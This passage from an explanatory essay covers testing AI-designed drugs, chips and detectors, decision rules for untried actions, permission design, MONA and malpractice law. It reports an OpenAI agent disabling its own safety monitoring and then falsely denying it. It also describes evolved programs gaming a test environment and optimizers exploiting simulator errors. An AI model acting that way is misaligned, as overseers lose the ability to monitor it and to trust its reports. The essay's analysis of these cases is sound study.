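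The paper's headline figure of seven active compounds out of 24 leaves out a less successful attempt on *S. aureus*, which started from a different fragment. A chemist chose five molecules from that attempt, but none was practical to make, so the researchers trimmed the fragment to make it easier to work with. They then made 16 molecules based on the trimmed version, and only one worked, barely, at the highest dose tested. Of 12 molecules they bought that contained the original fragment, six worked. Trimming the fragment helped the designs pass the synthesis stage but apparently made most of them fail the testing stage. With this attempt included, eight of the 40 AI-designed molecules were active, or 20% instead of 29%.

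Both molecules tested in mice reduced the infections they targeted. NG1, for gonorrhea, reduced the number of bacteria about a thousandfold compared with untreated mice. DN1, for *S. aureus*, reduced it about tenfold, similar to an antibiotic already in use. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes DN1 as able to "clear" the infection, which is a stronger claim than a tenfold reduction supports. When the study came out, neither molecule had reached human trials, and the nonprofit Phare Bio was modifying both for further testing.

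Laboratory tests matter for AI-designed proteins too. OpenAI warned in its account of its protein model GPT-4b micro that computer tests of such models are often of limited value, because better scores may not carry over to real use.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Half of all patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. AI systems built by Insilico Medicine chose the drug's target, a protein involved in scarring called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Both choices departed from precedent. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* notes that earlier proposed targets for the disease had not led to effective treatments in patients.

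Rentosertib became a candidate drug about 18 months after its target was chosen. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports making and testing 60 to 200 molecules in each program. Rentosertib then reduced scarring in animals and went through a phase 1 trial, which mainly tests safety, in 78 healthy people. A separate phase 1 trial in China gave similar results.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial in patients, a phase 2a trial at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Random assignment largely avoided the problem with the AI Clinician's records, which were hard to interpret because sicker patients had received different treatment.

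The trial mainly tested safety. Adverse events occurred in 43 of the 54 patients on the drug (80%) and 12 of the 17 on placebo (71%). Serious events related to treatment were uncommon. Liver problems and diarrhea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment.

The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. In the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, this rose by 98 ml on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 186. On placebo it fell by 20 ml, with an interval from −116 to 76. The difference is about 119 ml. Combining the two intervals in the usual way gives a margin of

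√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml,

so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to 250 ml. That is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the drug works.

The larger trial, which began in July 2026, is a phase 3 trial, the kind regulators usually rely on for approval. It will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company decided to skip phase 2b in China, which would normally have checked the dose and the apparent benefit in a medium-sized group. Skipping it saves time, but if the 119 ml was mostly luck, many more people will spend a year taking a drug that doesn't help them. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the US plan included another phase 2a trial, with 60 patients.

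*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico expects the first phase 3 results by December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030. The company identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so the whole process will take more than ten years, and AI shortened the first year or two. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, said that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

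If rentosertib works, this delay will harm patients, because most people diagnosed when phase 3 began will probably have died before they could get the drug outside a trial. But until somebody runs the trial, nobody can know whether rentosertib will work or fail as earlier ideas did, and giving everyone the drug now would make it much harder to find out.

### Strange chips and stranger detectors

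Engineers can often move through the stages faster, because a failed prototype usually hurts nobody. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton worked with partners at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, using AI to design antennas, filters, power splitters and other parts of wireless chips. They trained a neural network to predict from a metal structure's shape how it would transmit, reflect and radiate signals. They then searched for shapes with the desired properties using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best.

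James (2025) reports in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design* that the aim was to make chip design faster and cheaper. The resulting designs look like random patterns. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta told The Engineer. The Engineer reports that the designs were often more efficient than existing chips.

The researchers built a handful of the chips, and they worked. Engineers can measure a finished chip's signal without understanding its shape, much as a proof checker can verify a proof without grasping the idea behind it. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a larger, $10 million follow-up project, led by Sengupta, to automate more of the process.

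Gravitational-wave detectors are much harder to test because a full-size one has arms several kilometers long. They measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. In LIGO, the main American detector, a laser beam splits in two, travels along two 4-kilometer arms at right angles, and recombines. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms slightly, which changes the light that comes out.

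In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better layouts of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, so they built a simulated grid of parts with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. Setting a mirror to let all light through effectively removes it, so changing the numbers can change the layout.

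The search maximized sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies, with penalties for laser power that would damage the parts. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors. Before the comparison, the researchers tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for the same frequencies, so the gains came from new layouts and not just better settings.

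Most of the designs the team examined look odd to a specialist. These designs feed the arms from separate lasers, instead of splitting one beam between them, and put the beam splitter where the arms meet. One uses two 36-watt lasers in place of Voyager's single 152-watt one. The researchers could explain how several designs worked only after simplifying them from the original grid.

The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was, on average, 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could detect events 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it would cover about 4.1³, or 69, times as much space and could detect that many times as many events. For exploding stars, the average gain was 1.6, which could mean about 3.8 times as many detections. All of these gains come from simulation, and nobody has built any of the detectors.

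### Exploiting the simulator

The detector search also shows what can go wrong in the simulation stage. When the program scored each design at too few frequencies, the search found useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and poor in between. The researchers solved this by scoring each design at 100 frequencies.

After the search, Krenn and colleagues also found that heat in the mirrors would create far too much noise in some of the simplified designs. The original score had not included this noise. They raised the minimum distance between parts from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized the designs again. This reduced the noise, but the general-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full benefit at low frequencies.

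In both cases the simulator's physics was right but the score was incomplete. A simulator can also get the physics wrong, and an optimizer may then exploit the error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how this happened to Karl Sims in the 1990s. Sims was evolving simulated creatures made of blocks, and the fastest swimmers had the most offspring. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which shot them through the water at impossible speeds.

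The cause was a shortcut called Euler's method. The simulator moved time forward in small steps and treated each body part's speed and acceleration as constant during a step. For a weight swinging on a spring f times a second, this multiplies the energy at each step of h seconds by

1 + (2πfh)².

In reality, a swinging weight's energy would stay the same. Simulated in steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% more energy each second, which is easy to miss. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about 51-fold each second. Ordinary swimming was slow enough to keep the error small, so Sims had little reason to notice it before evolution favored the creatures that exploited it. Once the simulator was fixed, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

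Each new stage of testing, like any second check, helps only if it has different weaknesses from the one before. Running the faulty simulator again would have produced the same false result, that twitching was an excellent way to swim. A test in a real tank of water would not have shared the errors introduced by Euler's method. Similarly, laboratory tests of an antibiotic don't depend on the network that predicted it would work, so they revealed that 16 of the 22 freely designed molecules had no effect on *S. aureus*.

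### What a clean record can show

Suppose a new design passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller for any higher rate. So 300 clean tests leave a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. More generally, the limit after n clean tests is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

and statisticians call this the rule of three.

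| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The first row is the number of patients who took rentosertib in the phase 2a trial. A side effect that none of them had could still affect about 1 patient in 19. If half of the 320 patients in the phase 3 trial get the drug, a side effect that none of them has could still affect about 1 in 50.

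Some failures, such as bacteria becoming resistant to a drug, are much easier to look for. A few plates can hold a billion bacteria, far more than the number of patients any trial will ever have. When Krishnan and colleagues grew drug-resistant *S. aureus* on plates containing DN1, no colonies resistant to DN1 appeared in a week, and they put the frequency of resistance below 1 in a billion.

The rule also gives a rough idea of how quickly to expand. After 300 clean tests, a next stage of 3,000 uses would probably produce at most about 30 failures, while going straight to 3 million could produce 30,000. If each stage is ten times as large as the last clean one, the plausible maximum stays at about 30 failures per stage, and people have a chance to stop after the first few.

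Testing in stages works when each failure does limited harm and somebody notices it, but not when one failure could be a disaster. If an engineered microbe might escape and spread around the world, a small trial can cause the same disaster as a large one. Showing by testing alone that the risk is below 1 in a million per use would take 3 million uses without a disaster, each of which would risk causing one.

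The tests must also be independent and resemble later use. If 300 tests all take place in one hospital with the same staff and equipment, their results may be correlated. With a correlation of just 0.1, they would count as only about ten independent tests under the earlier formula for judges, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 26%. Testing a robot only on dry floors also can't show how it will brake on wet ones, however many tests it passes.

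The test itself can even change the conditions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while but then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

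Ofria then made the test inputs look like the normal ones, but the programs evolved to use their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time. A program that used them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then spread in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of programs copied itself in the main population, and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors. Selection had favored programs that passed the test and copied themselves quickly afterwards, though none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI system on its test results could have a similar effect.

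Even a test on perfectly representative patients can miss slow harms if it ends too soon. The 12-week rentosertib trial couldn't have revealed damage that takes a year to appear, however many patients it had enrolled. The 52-week trial will do better, and patients who want to continue may be able to take the drug for longer in a follow-up study, according to Proffitt. But that study will be "open label", meaning everyone knows who is taking the drug. If it has no placebo group and some patients' livers fail in the third year, doctors will have trouble telling whether the drug, the disease or age was responsible.

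## Deciding when an unprecedented action is allowed

Tests rarely remove all doubt, so somebody has to decide whether to go ahead with an action that no expert has taken. The decision depends on how likely the action is to work, how much people would gain if it did, and how much they would lose if it didn't.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the action succeeds, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it fails, both compared with sticking to usual practice. The expected value of acting is

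pG − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if

p > L / (L + G).

Suppose an untried plan has an 87% chance of being good, the figure from the earlier example of two independent checks. Success would gain 10 and failure would lose 100. The plan would need at least a 90.9% chance to break even, and its expected value is −4.3, so it shouldn't be allowed. Now suppose engineers keep the old system running alongside the new one, so they can switch back and lose only 20 if the plan fails. The plan then needs only a 66.7% chance to break even, and its expected value is +6.1, so it should be allowed, although its chance of working hasn't changed.

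The only hard part of the calculation is estimating the probability accurately. The table shows the largest loss the rule allows for a gain of 10, using the probabilities from the earlier examples.

| Evidence for the plan | Chance it is good | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| One passed check | 27% | 3.7 |
| Two passed checks with correlated errors | 52% | 10.8 |
| Two passed checks with independent errors | 87% | 67 |

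If the two checks share some blind spots, even the reversible plan is a bad bet, with an expected value of −4.4.

Small errors in p matter too. A system that gave its own plan a 95% chance of success would expect the irreversible version to be worth +4.5. If the true figure is 87%, going ahead loses 4.3 on average. Since high scores for untried actions tend to be too high, the system that proposes a plan shouldn't also supply p.

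The expected-value rule becomes nearly useless when the possible loss is enormous. If failure would mean a loss of a million, the plan needs a chance of success above 99.999%, and hardly anyone can estimate a probability that precisely for something nobody has tried. Expected value is also an average over many attempts, so it is a poor guide when the first failure would prevent any further ones. In such cases it makes more sense to set a fixed limit on the worst possible loss instead of calculating expected value.

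### Waiting, testing and doing nothing

Refusing counts as zero in these examples only because outcomes are measured against usual practice, which can itself be terrible. Suppose a patient on standard treatment is certain to lose 30. Compared with that, a plan that leaves the patient at +10 if it works and −100 if it fails offers a gain of 40 or a loss of 70, so it needs only a 63.6% chance of success to break even. With an 87% chance, its average outcome is −4.3, which is still bad but much better than −30. For the same reason, doctors accept risks for a dying patient that would be unacceptable for a healthy one.

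People easily overlook the harm refusing can do, because those who would have benefited from a rejected idea may never hear of it, while the victims of a failed experiment usually find out what happened to them.

Often there is a third option, which is to run a trial first. A trial that revealed for certain whether the plan works would be worth at most

min( pG, (1 − p)L ),

or 8.7 for the irreversible plan and 2.6 for the reversible one. Real trials make mistakes. The next table assumes a trial that passes 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, with errors unrelated to those of the earlier checks. It leaves out the cost of the trial itself.

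| Choice | Failure costs 100 | Failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −4.3 | 6.1 |
| Run a trial and act if the plan passes | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| The same, but the delay cuts the gain from 10 to 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The trial is decisive for the irreversible plan, because passing it raises the chance of success to about 98%. It helps the reversible plan only a little, and acting at once is slightly better if waiting reduces the gain by a fifth. A delay during which nobody learns anything only reduces the gain.

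A first attempt is worth far more if people can repeat a success. Suppose a plan has a 27% chance of working, with a gain of 10 if it works and a loss of 20 if it fails. A single use has an expected value of −11.9. But if a success would let people repeat the gain 100 times, and a failure would make them stop, the first attempt is worth about +258, and it would be worth making even with a 2% chance of success. This is probably the best argument for trying strange things. But someone has to notice the result, and whoever goes first bears the whole risk while others get most of the benefit. Medical researchers therefore have to get informed consent from their volunteers, and a system that experiments on a company's customers can't assume they have consented.

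### Proposing a plan and carrying it out

Most of these losses occur only when someone carries the plan out. A reader can throw away a bad proposal after a few minutes. If we value that reading time at 0.1 and a good proposal at 10, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance that the proposal is good is above 1%. The 2% chance in the earlier examples justifies reading a proposal but is far too low to justify acting on it.

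A system can be free to suggest unprecedented plans but still need permission to carry them out. The antibiotic researchers worked roughly this way. Their programs generated over 36 million molecules, and chemists made only a few dozen of them.

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol also had a version of this division, because Aja Huang placed the program's stones on the board. But requiring a person's permission protects people only if that person can refuse. Huang wasn't there to overrule the program, so the division had no effect on the game.

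The system must also be unable to act without permission. A planner that holds a company's passwords can carry out its own plan, so a careful designer would give the passwords to a separate program that performs only approved steps. Some proposals, such as a recipe for a toxin or an attack on encryption that banks still use, do harm as soon as somebody reads them, so producing one counts as an action and needs its own permission.

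Permission can also be vague. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The company said such behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

People constantly have to infer permission to get work done. An employee told to get a room ready for a meeting will move the chairs without asking, but knows not to disconnect the smoke alarm, even if it is in the way of the projector. Expert precedent suggests how far an instruction extends. An instruction can reasonably cover the steps that competent people normally take when they receive it, but anything they would almost never do needs explicit approval.

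### Untried or forbidden

Experts may avoid an action because it is against the rules. Before AlphaGo's move 37, professional Go players hardly ever played a shoulder hit on the fifth line in such a position. They also hardly ever secretly remove an opponent's stones. A model of expert play would give both actions a very low probability, although the shoulder hit is legal and removing the stones is cheating. A detector that measures only rarity can't distinguish them, so it needs the rules as well.

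Suppose a system looks for ways to shorten a hospital's waiting list. It might schedule operations in an order no scheduler has tried, or it might cut the rest that the law requires between nurses' shifts. Neither plan appears in the hospital's records, and both shorten the list. The illegal plan may well shorten it more, because people usually make rules against things somebody would otherwise gain from doing.

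The system should check the rules before applying the break-even formula. If it treats a forbidden step as just another option, a large enough estimated gain will always justify taking it. The estimate is also likely to leave out the harm the rule exists to prevent, such as a tired nurse giving the wrong dose.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it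 as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

Rules can be outdated or badly written, so a model that obeys them will sometimes fail at something important for no good reason. But the model can report which rule stopped it and propose a workaround, and someone with authority can then change the rule or grant an exception. This takes time, so it won't help in an emergency that lasts a few seconds. People have to agree on exceptions for those cases beforehand, just as the law already lets ambulances go through red lights.

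Workarounds are harder to define. When AlphaGo shortened the usual follow-up to the 3-3 invasion, it departed from the textbooks but broke no rule of Go, and a sensible code should allow that kind of novelty. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also fit the official wording, but it used an external force, which was not what most experts were interested in. To catch such a mismatch in a task where it did harm, a code would have to cover a rule's purpose as well as its wording, and somebody would have to judge that purpose.

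The Journal reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence about how well models would follow it or how many useful tasks they would fail.

### Learning from outcomes or from approval

A rule about permission doesn't specify how the system should learn which plans to propose. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that it should learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

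In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton criticize what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters underestimate, so their understanding limits its performance. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but somebody who has eaten the cake can judge it better. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

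Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checked them. Silver and Sutton also argue that a system that learned to reason from people a thousand years ago might have explained physical events by appealing to gods, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments, and an agent that only learns what experts already believe can't do the same.

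MONA rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast and, by design, excludes the outcomes that Silver and Sutton want to use. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system will then miss both good and bad strategies that people can't understand, because they don't think people can reliably tell the two apart.

Farquhar and colleagues say that whether this trade is good depends on how much is at stake on each side and how likely training is to find each kind of strategy. This is the break-even rule applied to a training method. Suppose ordinary reinforcement learning has a 10% chance of finding a brilliant strategy worth 10 units and a 1% chance of finding a harmful one that does 200 units of damage. The expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 2, so MONA is the better choice. If the harmful strategy would do only 50 units of damage, the expected loss is 0.5 and ordinary training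 is better. More capable systems could raise both the gain and the loss, so the researchers' 2025 advice, not to use MONA yet, needs regular revision.

Choosing MONA is also hard in practice, even when it is worth it, because a company can easily measure the performance it gives up but may never be able to observe the harm it avoids. If it compares two models by their scores, it will see only the lost performance.

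Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also see some safety benefits. An agent that learns from experience could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behavior. Its reward could also be set by a network that combines signals such as heart rate and steps taken, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. People could then correct a badly chosen goal before it does too much damage, though they admit that this doesn't guarantee good behavior. They also note that real-world experiments take time, which may slow down any AI that is trying to improve itself.

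The argument about the ceiling is sound, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would find move 37. But a reward can come from the environment and still be a flawed proxy. Some drugs lower heart rate without improving fitness, and exam results go up if the tutor sees the questions in advance. The user's feedback corrects this only if the user notices while the harm is still reversible. AlphaProof avoided the problem because its proof checker should reject every invalid proof, and nothing comparable exists for health.

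The two positions could be partly reconciled by letting a system learn from outcomes where mistakes do little harm and the score accurately measures success, as with formal proofs, and requiring approval for its actions elsewhere. They conflict most over actions whose consequences appear only in the real world, because the system can't learn from those consequences until somebody lets it act.

### When a doctor follows unusual advice

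In medicine, the law already influences this decision. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done, and that this caused an injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who get advice from an AI system. The table shows the results for advice that departs from the standard of care.

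| The AI's unusual advice is | The doctor | The patient is | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Not injured | No |
| Right | Rejects it | Injured | No |
| Wrong | Follows it | Injured | Probably |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Not injured | No |

In this table, a doctor who always rejects unusual advice is never liable. Following the advice offers no legal gain and a possible legal loss, so G in the break-even rule is zero and the required chance of success is 100%. Price and colleagues conclude that the legally safest way for doctors to use medical AI is to confirm what they already planned to do.

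The law can also penalize advice that is right on average. Suppose the standard treatment saves 70 of 100 patients and an unusual one would save 80. If doctors use the unusual one, 20 patients die, and some of their families can argue that the standard treatment would have worked. Some may be right, because the two treatments may not save the same people. If doctors use the standard treatment, 30 patients die, but their families have little basis for suing.

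In *Hunter v Hanley*, a 1955 Scottish case, the judge warned that treating every departure from normal practice as negligence would remove all incentive for progress in medicine. Under the test from that case, a doctor is negligent only if no doctor of ordinary skill, acting with ordinary care, would have done the same. Many US states similarly protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. Both rules protect doctors who use unusual treatments that some of their peers already use, but they give less protection to the first doctor to try one.

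Jurors may be more tolerant than the table suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care were judged more favorably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not protect doctors in the same way. But the participants read only short descriptions, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or receiving a judge's instructions.

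Ignoring an AI can also be legally risky for a doctor. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. Finding abnormalities is a normal part of a radiologist's job, so the experiment is only weak evidence about unprecedented treatments. Malpractice law may also be changing. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US judges, approved a restatement that relies less on what doctors customarily do and more on what is reasonable. If courts adopt it, it could help a doctor who follows unusual advice backed by good evidence.

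There is a good case for keeping some of the law's caution. Standard treatments have usually held up over long use, and a doctor at the bedside can't tell whether a strange recommendation is a discovery or an error. If only 27% of the unusual recommendations that pass a check are good, a doctor who follows them all will be wrong nearly three times out of four. In that case, a rule that makes doctors reject them protects more patients than it harms. The rule also gives developers a reason to run trials, in which volunteers have agreed to the risk and are monitored for harm. Once the profession accepts a trial's results, the treatment can become part of the standard of care, and the law starts to protect the doctors who use it.

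This works best when somebody will pay for the trial. A company with a patented drug such as rentosertib has a strong reason to pay for one. Fluids and the common vasopressors are cheap and long out of patent, so no manufacturer would earn much from proving that a different dose saves more people with sepsis. Unless a government or charity pays, a better dose could remain legally risky for decades because nobody has tested it.
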